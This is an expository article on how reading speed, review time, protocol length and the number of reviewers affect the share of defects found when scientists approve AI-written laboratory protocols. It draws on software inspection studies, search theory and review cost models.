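# How review time and protocol length affect the errors reviewers catch

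## What is measured when someone reviews a protocol

AI systems can now write instructions for laboratory experiments, and a scientist often has to approve them before people or robots carry them out. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an AI agent that turned a short request for a colour-mixing experiment into a complete plan in about three minutes. The software needs the user's explicit approval before it runs anything that changes the laboratory system. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic system that drafts cell-culture procedures from published papers, and a human must approve each draft before it is used in the laboratory. Simulating a procedure in advance could take over part of this work, but according to *PRISM* (2026), which studies such simulation, evaluations of AI-written procedures still rely mainly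 on expert review.

The number of errors a reviewer catches may depend on the length of the text and the time available to review it. Software engineers have studied this since the 1970s, using program code rather than laboratory procedures, and most of the vocabulary for measuring a review comes from them.

### Protocols, inspections and code review

A protocol is a written list of the steps in a laboratory procedure, in order, with the materials, quantities and conditions. Researchers generally write protocols in plain language, like recipes, and some have hundreds of steps. *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols* gives the example of a 90-step method for finding where proteins bind to DNA, which uses more than 30 reagents and 10 devices. Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018), in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, list 17 kinds of information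 they consider fundamental for someone else to carry out a protocol.

Software inspection is a formal procedure in which a small group of colleagues examines a finished piece of work, such as a design or code, only to find its defects. Michael Fagan developed it at IBM after moving from hardware to software there in 1971, as he recalls in Fagan (2002), *A History of Software Inspections*. Each reviewer first reads the material alone, and the hours this takes are the preparation time. The group then meets to collect the defects, and the author repairs them. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, a handbook page for the agency's projects, adds fixed roles: a moderator runs the inspection, a reader presents the material in portions, and a recorder lists the defects.

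Modern code review is lighter than inspection and usually has no meeting. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked on mailing lists. An author sends round a change, one or more people comment, the author revises it, and the change then joins the shared code. The projects they studied expected each change to be small, independent and complete. On today's platforms, such a proposed change is usually called a pull request. A scientist who approves an AI-written protocol reads alone, as in code review, but has to get through a whole finished document, as in an inspection.

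### Defects, length and yield

A defect is anything in the reviewed text that someone would have to change for the text to do its job, so that job has to be clear first. Fagan defined a defect as a failure to meet the exit criteria that the team had set in advance for the stage that produced the work. For protocols, *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of defect: a wrong parameter or reagent, a missing step, an instruction too vague to follow, and an inconsistency between two distant steps. A missing step can be obvious. In one of 35 trials, the agent that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested wrote a protocol that mixed the colours without fetching a beaker. An inconsistency between distant steps is harder to see because each step may look fine alone. Such a defect is called delocalised, meaning that it is visible only to a reader who compares two or more distant parts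 of the text.

Reviewers' remarks include more than defects. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues sorted reviewers' remarks at the telecommunications company Lucent by how they were resolved. A remark counted as a true defect only if the author had to make a change that affected how the program ran. Other remarks that led to a fix were maintenance issues, and those that needed no action were false positives. Rigby and colleagues had only archived discussions, so they counted "issues", which include questions and reviewers' misunderstandings. Counts from the two studies are therefore not comparable, and a count of a scientist's comments on a protocol would have the same problem.

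Length is how much material a reviewer has in front of them at one time, measured in lines of code, pages or protocol steps. Steps are an awkward unit because the same instruction can count as one step or many. Li and colleagues give the example of adding blue dye to every occupied well of a plate, which is one operation for a human reader but which their software expands into 17 separate transfers, one for each well. Counting each transfer as a step could make a protocol many times longer without adding any decisions to check. Comparisons of length are therefore only meaningful if the steps are roughly equal in detail.

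The review rate is length divided by reading time:

review rate = length / time

In an invented assay, a technician puts food colouring of different strengths into the wells of a plastic plate, and an instrument measures how much light passes through each well. One version of the protocol has 30 steps, and a scientist has an hour to approve it, which allows two minutes per step. A second version, with more colours and more plates, has 240 steps. If the scientist still has only an hour, each step gets 15 seconds, and the review rate rises from 30 steps an hour to 240. The scientist has to read faster because the protocol is longer and the time is fixed. Reviewing the second version at two minutes per step would take eight hours.

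Yield is the share of the defects present that the review finds:

yield = defects found / defects present

If the 30-step version contains six defects and the scientist finds four, the yield is 67%. The two defects the scientist missed are called escaped defects.

Many studies instead report the density of defects found, which is the number found divided by length. In the example it is 4/30, or about 0.13 per step. This density equals the yield multiplied by the true density of defects in the text, so it can change even when the yield does not. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) point out in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* that a high count of defects may come from a good review or from a bad text. The density found is easy to confuse with yield, and AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an article on review records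 from Cisco, treats the number found, adjusted for length, as a decent measure of how effective a reviewer is.

That reading is safe only if longer and shorter texts have the same true density. Suppose instead that both versions of the plate assay contain six defects, and that the scientist finds three in each. The yield is 50% both times, but the density of defects found is 0.1 per step in the short version and 0.0125 in the long one. This eightfold fall comes entirely from dividing by more steps. On a chart of density against length, the reviewer would seem overwhelmed by long documents. Laitenberger and colleagues caution against one earlier analysis for this reason, as size was on both sides of its equation. They also cite evidence that larger pieces of software tend to have proportionally fewer defects. The same problem affects charts of density against review rate, since length is part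 of the rate too.

### Three claims about time and length

Advice on reviewing tends to run three claims together:

- **Speed:** reading faster lowers yield.
- **Length:** a longer text lowers yield even at the same review rate.
- **Fatigue:** yield falls as reading time accumulates.

Speed, fatigue and length could each cause reviewers to miss errors without the others, and they call for different remedies. If speed is the only problem, the scientist with 240 steps needs eight hours. If fatigue is the problem, the scientist needs breaks during those eight hours. If length itself matters, more time and breaks would not be quite enough, and someone would have to shorten the protocol or divide it into parts that make sense separately.

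Claims about pace and length are hard to separate in an early set of records, the 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that Kelly, Sherif and Hops (1990) analysed in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*. They report in the abstract that a faster pace went with a lower density of defects found, but in the conclusions they attribute the fall to the number of pages in a single inspection. Both statements rest on the same chart, which plots defects per page against pages per inspection. Since the laboratory limited meetings to two hours, an inspection with many pages was generally also a fast one, so the chart can't show whether pace or length mattered. The chart also doesn't measure yield, because its vertical axis is the density of defects found.

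Separating the claims takes some care even in an experiment, because changing the protocol's length, the review rate or the review time always changes at least one of the other two.

To test whether slower reading catches more defects, an experimenter would give comparable readers the same 30 steps, with the same defects, and either half an hour or an hour to review them. The readers given an hour may tire more, which would work against them. If they still find more defects, that is good evidence that slower reading helps. If both groups find the same number, the result would be hard to interpret, because fatigue might have cancelled out the benefit of reading slowly.

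Testing the effect of length requires holding the review rate constant, so review time grows with the text. The short version of the plate assay takes an hour and the long one takes eight, so a lower yield on the long one might be due only to tiredness. One way to address this is to spread the long version over eight one-hour sittings on different days. Another is to put identical defects into the first 30 steps of both versions and count only those, because readers reach them equally fresh. But this second design leaves out delocalised defects, where a length effect seems most plausible. For example, if step 3 prepares enough dye for 24 wells and step 200 fills 32, the reader has to remember a number across 197 steps, and the short version has no equivalent.

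To test the fatigue claim, the experimenter holds length and rate fixed and compares reviewers' performance early and late in the same sitting. Different readers should start at different places in the text so that the hardest passage doesn't come last for everyone. Laitenberger and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the number of defects found levels off as reviewers put in more effort: reviewers tire, other deadlines press on them, and the remaining defects are harder to detect. The third would slow even a rested reader on a second pass, so the experimenter must also keep first readings separate from rereadings.

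Records from working organisations also raise the question of causation. Porter and colleagues set out four conditions for saying that A causes B: A comes first, the two are correlated, no other factor accounts for the correlation, and there is a mechanism. Review rate may not meet the first condition, because a reviewer who meets many defects may slow down to understand them and write them up, in which case finding defects causes slow reading. It may not meet the third either, because careful people may both read slowly and find more, even if slowness itself has no effect. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tried to address such rival explanations statistically, using two sets of 371 and 246 programs from a software training method. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence only of factors that someone has recorded.

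Good practice can also hide the effect of review speed. NASA tells moderators to base inspection time on the amount of material and to limit each meeting to two hours. A team that planned on two minutes a step would need four meetings for the 240-step assay. Because a team that keeps to such a plan reads everything at about the same rate, its records will hold little evidence about speed.

### Why yield is hard to know

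Calculating yield requires knowing the number of defects present, which no one knows outside an experiment. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, faced this problem in 88 inspections of a real product at Lucent and considered three substitutes. One of these, the density of defects found, was available immediately, but they judged it inaccurate because it assumes that all code has the same true defect density.

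Their next candidate was capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds eight defects, another independently finds six, and four are on both lists, the simplest version estimates the total as 8 × 6 / 4, or 12. The two reviewers found ten between them, so they missed about two. The researchers dropped the method because reviewers at Lucent often found completely different defects, and with no overlap the simple formula divides by zero.

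The remaining option was to follow the code through testing and into use and count the defects that surfaced later. Porter and colleagues considered this the most accurate option, though it takes until well after the project ends and some defects may never surface. Those undiscovered defects can considerably inflate a review's yield, the share of defects it appears to have caught. Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, examined programmers on a training course who reviewed their own code and then compiled and tested it. The reviews had found 62% of the coding defects that eventually came to light. Because testing misses defects too, Vallespir and Nichols recalculated the yield on the working assumption that testing catches only half of the defects that reach it. The yield fell to 51% because the estimated total number of defects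 had grown. Yields from working records are, in this sense, upper limits.

For protocols, evidence of errors gathered after the review would have to come from the bench, and it is likely to be less reliable than a software test. A plate of food colouring can give odd readings because of a defect in the text, a badly calibrated pipette or a technician who skipped a well. A wrong incubation time may alter the result only slightly and go unnoticed.

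Experimenters can plant defects in a protocol so that they know what there was to find, apart from any defects the text already had. Li and colleagues did this to test AI systems, altering validated biology protocols to make 2,000 test cases, each with a single known error. They also assembled 259 cases with naturally occurring errors from protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Domain experts had to find those errors first, so the total number of errors to find itself comes from a review and leaves out any the experts missed.

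Planted defects may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones people and machines really make. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the language models that Li and colleagues tested, named the right kind of error in 50.8% of the planted cases and 43.6% of the natural ones, although its repairs scored slightly better on the natural ones. Scientists may perform differently, but this result is reason enough not to assume that a yield measured on planted defects will hold for natural ones.

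## Mathematical models of review time and errors found

Search theory, which deals with problems such as spotting a drifting lifeboat from an aircraft, offers a simple way to quantify the claim that reading faster lowers yield. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) sets out the mathematics, most of which comes from B. O. Koopman. In a review, the object of the search is a defect and the search area is the text.

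### Yield and the review rate

Suppose a scientist has a 7.4% chance of noticing a defect in any ten seconds spent on the faulty step. Two minutes on the step amount to twelve such looks. The defect escapes only if all twelve fail, which has a probability of 0.926 to the power of 12, or about 40%, so the yield is 60%. Making the looks shorter and more numerous leads to a general formula:

yield = 1 − exp(−a / R)

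R is the review rate in steps an hour, exp is the exponential function, and a measures how easily the reader sees defects, so it is larger for a more observant reader or more obvious defects. The ratio a/R corresponds to what search planners call coverage, the area they can effectively sweep divided by the area they have to search.

If we assume that the scientist with the 30-step plate assay finds 60% of the defects in an hour, *a* is about 27.5. At 240 steps an hour, the same reader's yield falls to 1 − exp(−27.5/240), or about 11%. The table shows the average results if both versions of the assay have one defect per 15 steps.

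| | 30 steps in 1 hour | 240 steps in 1 hour | 240 steps in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Yield | 60% | 11% | 60% |
| Defects found | 1.2 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| Defects escaped | 0.8 | 14.3 | 6.4 |

A scientist finds slightly more defects in an hour on the long protocol than in an hour on the short one, because there are more to find. The scientist might feel that the hour went well, yet about 18 times as many defects escape as from the short protocol. Making the protocol even longer would hardly change the number found in an hour, which can't exceed about 1.8 on average at this defect density. Spending eight hours on the long protocol restores the yield to 60%, but 6.4 defects escape, eight times as many as from the short one.

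Koopman's formula describes random search, in which some places get several looks and others get none. A scientist reads a protocol in order, which should waste less attention, but how much this helps depends on how reliable each look is. The U.S. Coast Guard compares searches with just enough effort to cover an area once. Random search finds 63% of the objects. An orderly search finds all of them if the searcher never misses an object within range, 75% if the searcher sweeps a strip twice as wide but notices only half of what is in it, and 68% if the strip is four times as wide and the searcher notices a quarter. People often read past errors, so a reader is probably closer to the less reliable searchers. The difference is small at high speed because a hurried reader has little time to look at anything twice. Even a perfectly orderly and reliable reader with the same a would find only 11.5%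 of the defects at 240 steps an hour.

The experimental support for the exponential curve comes from visual search rather than reading. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), a paper on finding military targets in images, cites a 1960 experiment by Krendel and Wodinsky in which observers looked for a small bright spot on a plain background. The probability that they had found it rose with time along this curve. Trained soldiers looking for targets in rural scenes followed it approximately, but their success levelled off below 100% because some of them would never have found the target however long they looked. Protocol review probably has a similar ceiling, because a scientist who doesn't know that two reagents react with each other won't learn it by spending more time on the step.

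### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only the first of the three claims, the one about speed. At a constant review rate, yield does not depend on protocol length, and the formula leaves out fatigue, which would lower a over time. If a fell by 10% after each hour (an invented figure), eight hours on the long protocol would give a yield of 47% instead of 60%. The formula also fits delocalised defects poorly, because a reviewer who has forgotten step 3 won't notice that step 200 conflicts with it, however long they spend on step 200.

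The formula also spreads the reader's time evenly over the steps, which is sensible if every step is equally likely to contain a defect. In that case, a scientist who spent the whole hour on the first 30 of the 240 steps would find 1.2 defects rather than 1.7. But if all 16 defects were in the 60 steps that depend on calculated volumes, and the scientist knew this, reading only those steps would find about 5.9 defects in the same hour. Knowing which steps are likely to contain defects can therefore make up for part of the lost time.

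The least realistic assumption may be that all defects are equally hard to see. Suppose instead that half are easy and half are hard, and that in an hour on the 30 steps the reader misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. The average is still 40%, so the reader finds as many defects in the first hour as before, but further hours add less.

| Hours spent on the 30 steps | Yield, equal difficulty | Yield, half easy and half hard |
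|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 83% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% |

After the first hour, seven out of eight remaining defects are hard ones. Returns would diminish even if all defects were equally hard, because fewer remain, but here the remaining ones are also harder to find. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that this holds for any mixture of easier and harder defects. If m is the chance of missing a particular defect in one check, the chance of missing it in two is m². The average of m² over all defects is at least the square of the average m, and the difference is the variance of m. A second check is therefore expected to find fewer defects than the average miss rate suggests, unless all defects are equally hard.

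In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) criticised an earlier model in which a proofreader has the same chance of catching every misprint. Tierney let that chance vary between misprints and calculated how many would remain. The earlier model's estimate became less accurate with each rereading. After four readings, it was wrong by a factor of at least 2.5 in every case considered, and by a factor of 22 in a case that Tierney found quite plausible, where the average chance of catching a misprint was 90%.

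Hurrying also lowers the yield less when defects differ in difficulty. With the same half-and-half mixture of easy and hard defects, the yield at 240 steps an hour is about 15% rather than 11%, because even a quick reader catches some of the easy ones. The curve is flatter at both ends than the simple formula predicts, so a value of a measured at one speed may give wrong predictions at another. Such a mixture could partly explain the levelling off that Laitenberger and colleagues measured in reviews at Lucent, although the formula produces some levelling off without one.

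### Adding reviewers

The usual formula for several reviewers has the same structure. If each reviewer independently has a probability p of finding a defect, the chance that at least one of k reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Laitenberger and colleagues illustrate this with p = 0.4. One reviewer finds 40% of the defects, two find 64%, three 78% and four 87%, so each additional reviewer finds fewer new ones than the one before.

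In the search model, each reviewer misses a defect with probability exp(−a/R). Two equal reviewers both miss it with the square of that probability, exp(−2a/R). One reviewer who reads for twice as long, and so halves the review rate R, has the same chance of missing it. On the short protocol, a second hour of review raises the yield from 60% to 84%, whether the same scientist or an equally good colleague does it. Eight scientists who each skim all 240 steps in one hour reach a combined yield of 60%, the same as one scientist who reads for eight hours.

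A second reader has some practical advantages that the formula omits, such as arriving fresh and being able to work at the same time as the first. Apart from such effects, a second person can add more than extra time only by noticing different things. Suppose a biologist finds biological defects easy and robotics defects hard, a robotics engineer finds the reverse, and each kind makes up half the defects. With the hourly miss rates used above, 0.1 for easy defects and 0.7 for hard ones, the biologist alone finds 60% of the defects in one hour and 75% in two. Two biologists working an hour each also find 75%. A biologist and an engineer working an hour each find 93%, because the probability that both miss any given defect is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

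Littlewood and colleagues found a real example of this in an experiment on software for railway signals. They trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it, and planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs. Their analysis used 27 checkers and 36 testers. In the second program, the average checker missed 44% of the faults and the average tester 49%. The researchers calculated from each fault's miss rate that two checks would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected, whereas one check and one test would leave 17.9%. For one fault, the miss rate was 15% among checkers and 94% among testers, while for another it was 81% among checkers and 28% among testers. In the first program, one check and one test would leave 19.9% of the faults undetected, compared with 23.5% for two checks. The exact percentages don't mean much with only eight faults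 in each program, but they show how adding a weaker method can catch more faults than repeating a stronger one.

Two people using the same method may miss the same errors more often than they would if their misses were independent. *What probability distribution describes search?* cites an experiment in which pairs of observers missed the same targets more often than the product of their individual miss rates would predict. If the same holds for two scientists with the same training, the formula for k reviewers will overestimate how many errors they catch together.

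Overlap also distorts estimates of how many defects remain. The capture-recapture formula depends on the readers being independent, as does the mathematician George Pólya's argument for it, which *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) sets out. Suppose a text has 100 defects of the half-and-half kind and two similar readers each find 60. They will have about 45 in common, more than the 36 expected if they were independent, so the formula gives a total of 60 × 60 / 45, or 80. Together they have found 75, so only five defects seem to remain, but the true number is 25. The biologist and the engineer would have only 27 in common, and the formula would give 133, which is too high. Agreement between two similar reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a protocol is nearly clean.

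### The review rate that costs least

In all these models, more reading time finds more defects, so none of them gives a point at which to stop. For that, someone has to weigh the cost of reading against the cost of escaped defects. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* does this for industrial inspectors. For code inspections, McCann (2004), in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, built a model at the defence company Lockheed Martin. It measures all costs in hours of labour:

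total cost = fixed costs + D × S / R + 4 × I × S × E + 20 × I × S × (1 − E)

S is the number of lines of code and R is the preparation rate in lines per hour of labour, so S/R is the preparation time. Multiplying this by D gives the total labour of the inspection. McCann sets D at 4, which assumes three hours of meeting for every hour of preparation.

The other two terms are the time spent on repairs. I is the number of defects per line, which McCann sets at 0.04, or 40 per thousand lines. E is the inspection's yield, which McCann calls effectiveness. Repairing a defect found in the inspection takes 4 hours, while finding and repairing one during testing takes 20. Each defect the inspection misses therefore takes an extra 16 hours, which is T in the formula below. McCann also assumes in this example that testing catches every defect the inspection missed.

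Effectiveness falls in a straight line as preparation gets faster:

E = 1 − 0.00075R

Only two parts of the total cost then depend on speed. Reading costs D × S / R, which falls as R rises, and escaped defects cost T × I × S × 0.00075R, which rises with it. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, and solving for R gives the best rate:

R* = √(D / (T × I × 0.00075))

With McCann's values, this is the square root of 4/0.00048, or about 91 lines an hour, and the effectiveness at that rate is 93%. For a thousand lines, preparation takes 11 hours and the meeting 33. Reviewers find about 37 of the 40 defects, and the three or so that escape add another 44 hours, for a total of 88. At 300 lines an hour, the total is 157 hours. Reading at half or twice the best rate adds only 25% to the total.

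R counts hours of labour, so a rate of 91 lines an hour could describe one person reading at that speed or three people each reading the same text at 274 lines an hour. The formula gives the same result in both cases, as does the search model.

Length appears in both costs, so it cancels out of the best rate. Preparation time should therefore grow in proportion to length, from about 1.1 hours for 100 lines to 11 hours for 1,000. This holds only if the other quantities stay the same as the text grows. McCann shows data from two Java programs in which revisions per line fell roughly inversely with the square root of component size. If revisions are a fair stand-in for defects, as McCann assumes, a component 16 times as long has a quarter of the defect density, and its best rate is twice as fast. But if length itself makes defects harder to see, effectiveness would fall more steeply with speed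 in a long text, and the best rate would be slower.

The best review rate varies with the inverse square root of both defect density and the extra cost of an escaped defect. With a quarter as many defects per line, the best rate doubles to about 183 lines an hour, because reading slowly finds fewer additional defects. If the extra cost of an escaped defect is four times as high, the best rate halves to about 46. Removing the meeting, so that D is 1, also gives 46, because each hour of preparation no longer adds three more hours of work. This case applies to a scientist who approves a protocol alone, but a review budget for protocols would need its own values for all these quantities.

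The square root comes from assuming that effectiveness falls in a straight line as review speed increases. This can't be right at all speeds, because the line reaches zero effectiveness at about 1,333 lines an hour and goes negative beyond that. McCann recommends a curve instead near either end of the range, and the exponential search formula is one candidate. If *a* is set so that this formula also gives 93% at 91 lines an hour, the best rates change as follows.

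| Case | Best rate, straight line | Best rate, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| McCann's values | 91 lines an hour | 67 lines an hour |
| A quarter of the defects per line | 183 | 107 |
| Four times the extra cost of an escaped defect | 46 | 48 |
| No meeting | 46 | 48 |

The best review rate doesn't depend on length under either curve, and each change moves it in the same direction under both. The size of the change in rate is much less certain. With cleaner text, the best rate doubles under the straight line but rises by only 60% under the exponential curve. A reviewer also has to estimate the defect density before reading, when there may be little evidence to base the estimate on.

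McCann's numbers are based on little data. Lockheed Martin's records were private, so McCann published simulated data with the same characteristics. The significance test for the line's slope has seven degrees of freedom, so the line was fitted to only eight or nine points. The 93% yield is an upper limit, like other yields from working records, and would drop to 87% if testing had caught only half of the defects that reached it. McCann also extends the model to include the cost of defects that customers find after delivery, which makes the best review rate slower.

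## Industrial records of code inspections

The best-known limits on reading speed and length come from organisations that recorded their own reviews. These records cover professionals working on real software, often in hundreds or thousands of reviews. But the reviewers mostly chose their own speed, and few records include the number of defects present.

### Fagan's reading speeds

Fagan published rates for scheduling inspections in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Code reviewers were to prepare at 125 lines an hour and cover 150 lines an hour in the meeting. Design reviewers were to prepare at 100 lines an hour and cover 130 in the meeting. At the code rates, a team of four spends about 59 hours of labour preparing and meeting for a thousand lines, before anyone repairs a defect.

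The figures came from IBM's experience with systems programming, such as operating systems. Fagan called them conservative and suggested that teams start with them and later schedule from their own history. They were planning figures, and Fagan did not derive them by comparing fast inspections with slow ones. To prepare, participants read the code alone, mainly to understand it. They found most errors in the meeting, where one of them talked the others through the code. A scientist who approves a protocol alone has to understand it and find its errors in one reading.

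One of Fagan's own examples shows how poorly the figures transfer to other work. In 1975, the insurer Aetna inspected a business program of 4,439 statements. Reviewers prepared for the code inspections at 709 statements an hour, and the meetings covered 539 an hour. Fagan described these speeds as four to six times those for systems programming. Yet Aetna's inspections found 82% of all the errors known after six months of use, while inspections in one systems programming case found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. The Aetna program may have been easier to read, so the comparison doesn't show that faster reading is better. A speed in lines an hour is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the lines are.

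Fagan limited sessions to two hours because he observed that most teams' yield tended to fall after that. It tended to recover after a different activity, so he accepted two such sessions a day. His article gives no figures for the decline.

Later work at Bell Labs used more evidence. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) combines records of several hundred code inspections with the results of later testing. Its model relates effort per thousand lines of code to the effectiveness of the inspection, and has been used to set recommended levels of preparation and reading speed.

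### The Cisco code reviews

Much of the current advice on review length goes back to a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers of the teleconferencing product MeetingPlace reviewed every change before adding it to the shared code. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines. Reviewers wrote their comments in a program called Code Collaborator instead of holding meetings. The program also logged the lines reviewed and the person-hours spent.

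According to an interview in Dr. Dobb's, Jason Cohen, whose book reports the study, founded Smart Bear Software, which makes Code Collaborator. This commercial interest matters most for the claim that reviews with the tool find as many defects as formal inspections in a fifth of the time. No one at Cisco carried out formal inspections for comparison, as Conley (2009) points out in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a reader's account of the book chapter.

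The summary article, which CM Crossroads also published, recommends that reviewers take on no more than 200 lines at once, or 400 at most, read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 minutes. A current teaching text, Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review*, still presents these limits as the "400-Line Rule" and the "60-Minute Clock". Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the 400-line maximum, although a few very large changes may account for much of that average.

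The evidence on defects comes from far fewer reviews than the headline figure. According to Conley, the researchers did not fully trust the tool's defect log, so they picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects in the discussions. They counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. In this sample, 61% of the reviews found no defects, and about 117 found at least one. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that line counts should include comments and blanks, because reviewers often ask for a better comment. Fagan's line counts left comments out, so the review speeds from Cisco and IBM aren't directly comparable.

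The summary article wrongly derives its 60-minute limit from its other two limits, which are to read no more than 400 lines and to read no faster than 400 lines an hour. Reading 400 lines within the speed limit takes at least an hour. A reviewer who reads them at 200 lines an hour stays within both limits but takes two hours.

The study also measured time, using person-hours logged by the tool, and Conley reports that the book chapter describes a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour. But total review time is poor evidence of fatigue, because it doesn't show when the reviewer found each defect. Cohen later returned to the subject in O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, where the chart of declining performance came from a study by Dunsmore published in 2000, not from Cisco.

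### Why defects per line fall in longer reviews

The length limit is based on a chart in which the density of defects found falls as reviews get longer. If every review found exactly two defects, regardless of the change's length, the density would fall tenfold between 100 and 1,000 lines. The last two columns of the table give the yield under two assumptions about how many defects were present.

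| Lines reviewed | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Yield if every change has 4 defects | Yield if there are 40 defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 400 | 2 | 5 | 50% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 5% |

Both cases give the same chart of density against length, even though the reviewers did equally well at every length in the first case and ten times worse on the longest change in the second. Real changes probably fall between the two, because a long change may consist largely of renamed variables or moved text.

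Such a chart can also appear to have a threshold where none exists. In the table, density falls by 10 between 100 and 200 lines but by only 3 between 400 and 1,000. The curve drops steeply and then flattens, and readers may place a limit where the slope seems to change. Smart Bear Software's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a white paper on the Cisco study, describes a dramatic fall above 200 lines and a density of almost zero after 400. Two defects in 400 lines would look close to zero on a chart that also shows densities above 100. In very short reviews the effect is reversed, since any Cisco review of 30 lines or fewer that found a defect was above the average of 32 defects per thousand lines.

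Software engineers had already met this problem in studying the size of program components. In *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000) examined the belief that components have an ideal size, and that smaller or larger ones have more faults per line. Published estimates of the ideal ranged from fewer than 100 lines to 877, and one put it at 200 to 400 lines in any programming language, the same range as the Cisco limit. Much of the evidence was charts plotting faults per line against component length in lines. When El-Emam and colleagues compared two of these published curves with the underlying fault counts, small components no longer looked worse, because larger components had more faults.

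They also quote a formula for the correlation that division creates when the number of faults has nothing to do with size. Rearranged and applied to reviews, it is:

r ≈ −V_L / √(V_L² + V_D²)

V_L is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, and V_D is the same ratio for the number of defects found. If V_L and V_D are equal, the correlation between length and density is about −0.71. If V_L is twice V_D, the correlation is about −0.89. The formula is approximate, but it gives a strong negative correlation even when the number of defects reviewers find is unrelated to length.

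The problem remains even if reviewers find more defects in longer texts, as long as the number grows less than proportionally to length. For example, if reviewers find one defect plus another for every 200 lines, they find 1.5 in 100 lines and 6 in 1,000, so the density falls from 15 to 6 per thousand lines. The chart of density against length is flat only if the number found is proportional to length. El-Emam and colleagues note that a flat chart is also misleading, because it hides that larger components have more faults.

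They then tested directly for a threshold in three software systems, two written in C++ and one in Java. The components were classes, units of code that combine data with the operations on it. Using four measures of size, they found no point at which faults suddenly became more common. They studied faults in components, not the share that reviewers find, so length could still affect reviewers. But a chart like Cisco's gives no good reason to put the limit at 200 or 400 lines.

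Cohen's explanation for the supposed length effect also fits the records poorly. Cohen suggests in the summary article that reviewers do a worse job on each file in a large review because they don't want to spend weeks on it. If that were the main reason, they should have read long changes faster, but Conley reports no clear correlation between the amount of code and reading speed. Any fall in yield with length would therefore need another cause, such as fatigue or the difficulty of keeping a long change in mind.

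### What the Cisco records say about speed

The chart behind the speed limit has a related weakness, because length is part of both the density and the review rate. Multiplying the two cancels it out:

density of defects found × review rate = defects found per hour

The summary article gives about 15 defects an hour as typical. If reviewers find defects at that rate whatever their reading speed, they find 100 per thousand lines at 150 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. A chart of defect density against speed would then fall steeply because the same number of defects is divided by more lines, and it would show only that reviewers find defects at a steady rate.

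A steady number of defects found per hour could still mean that slower reading helps. In the search model, a hurried reader finds nearly the same number of defects in an hour however long the text is, so spending more hours on the same text finds more defects. But the rate could also be steady because of the time needed to discuss and record each defect. If that takes four minutes and reviewers spend little time on anything else, they will record about 15 defects an hour, and the length of the review will depend on how many they find.

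The evidence that the pace was steady is also weak. According to the book, as quoted by Conley, 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour, whatever their size. Since 61% of the sampled reviews found none, most of this 94% probably had a pace of zero. The figure is better evidence of an upper limit than of a constant pace.

The book also reports that 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average density of defects found. But reviews that found nothing are below average at any speed, and they made up 61% of the sample. If the 87% includes them, it should be compared with a baseline of at least 61%, not 50%.

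Cohen's limits are based on comparisons between different changes. The records contain a starting point for a better test, because Conley mentions several cases in which reviewers spent very different amounts of time on the same code. Comparing those reviewers would hold the code's length and number of defects constant, so if the slower ones found more defects, they would have had a higher yield.

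Cohen attributed a low defect density sometimes to bad reviewing and sometimes to good code. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change, and these reviews found few defects. Cohen concluded that writing the notes had led authors to correct their own mistakes first. He based this on a sample of 300 such reviews, in which reviewers often argued with the notes or examined other parts of the code. Conley thinks it more likely that the notes made reviewers less critical. In the interview with Dr. Dobb's, Cohen also recommended using a high defect density to identify risky code, much as Fagan had used it to find error-prone modules.

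In a white paper, Smart Bear Software promises a yield of 70 to 90% to those who keep to the limits on length and time. The defect density from Cisco can't support that promise, because the paper defines density as the number of defects found, "not how many there are".

### Programmers who reviewed their own code

Training records provide a better measure. Kemerer and Paulk used data from the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers complete a series of assignments and log their time and defects at each stage. Compiling and testing follow each review, so the logs allow an estimate of yield as well as density.

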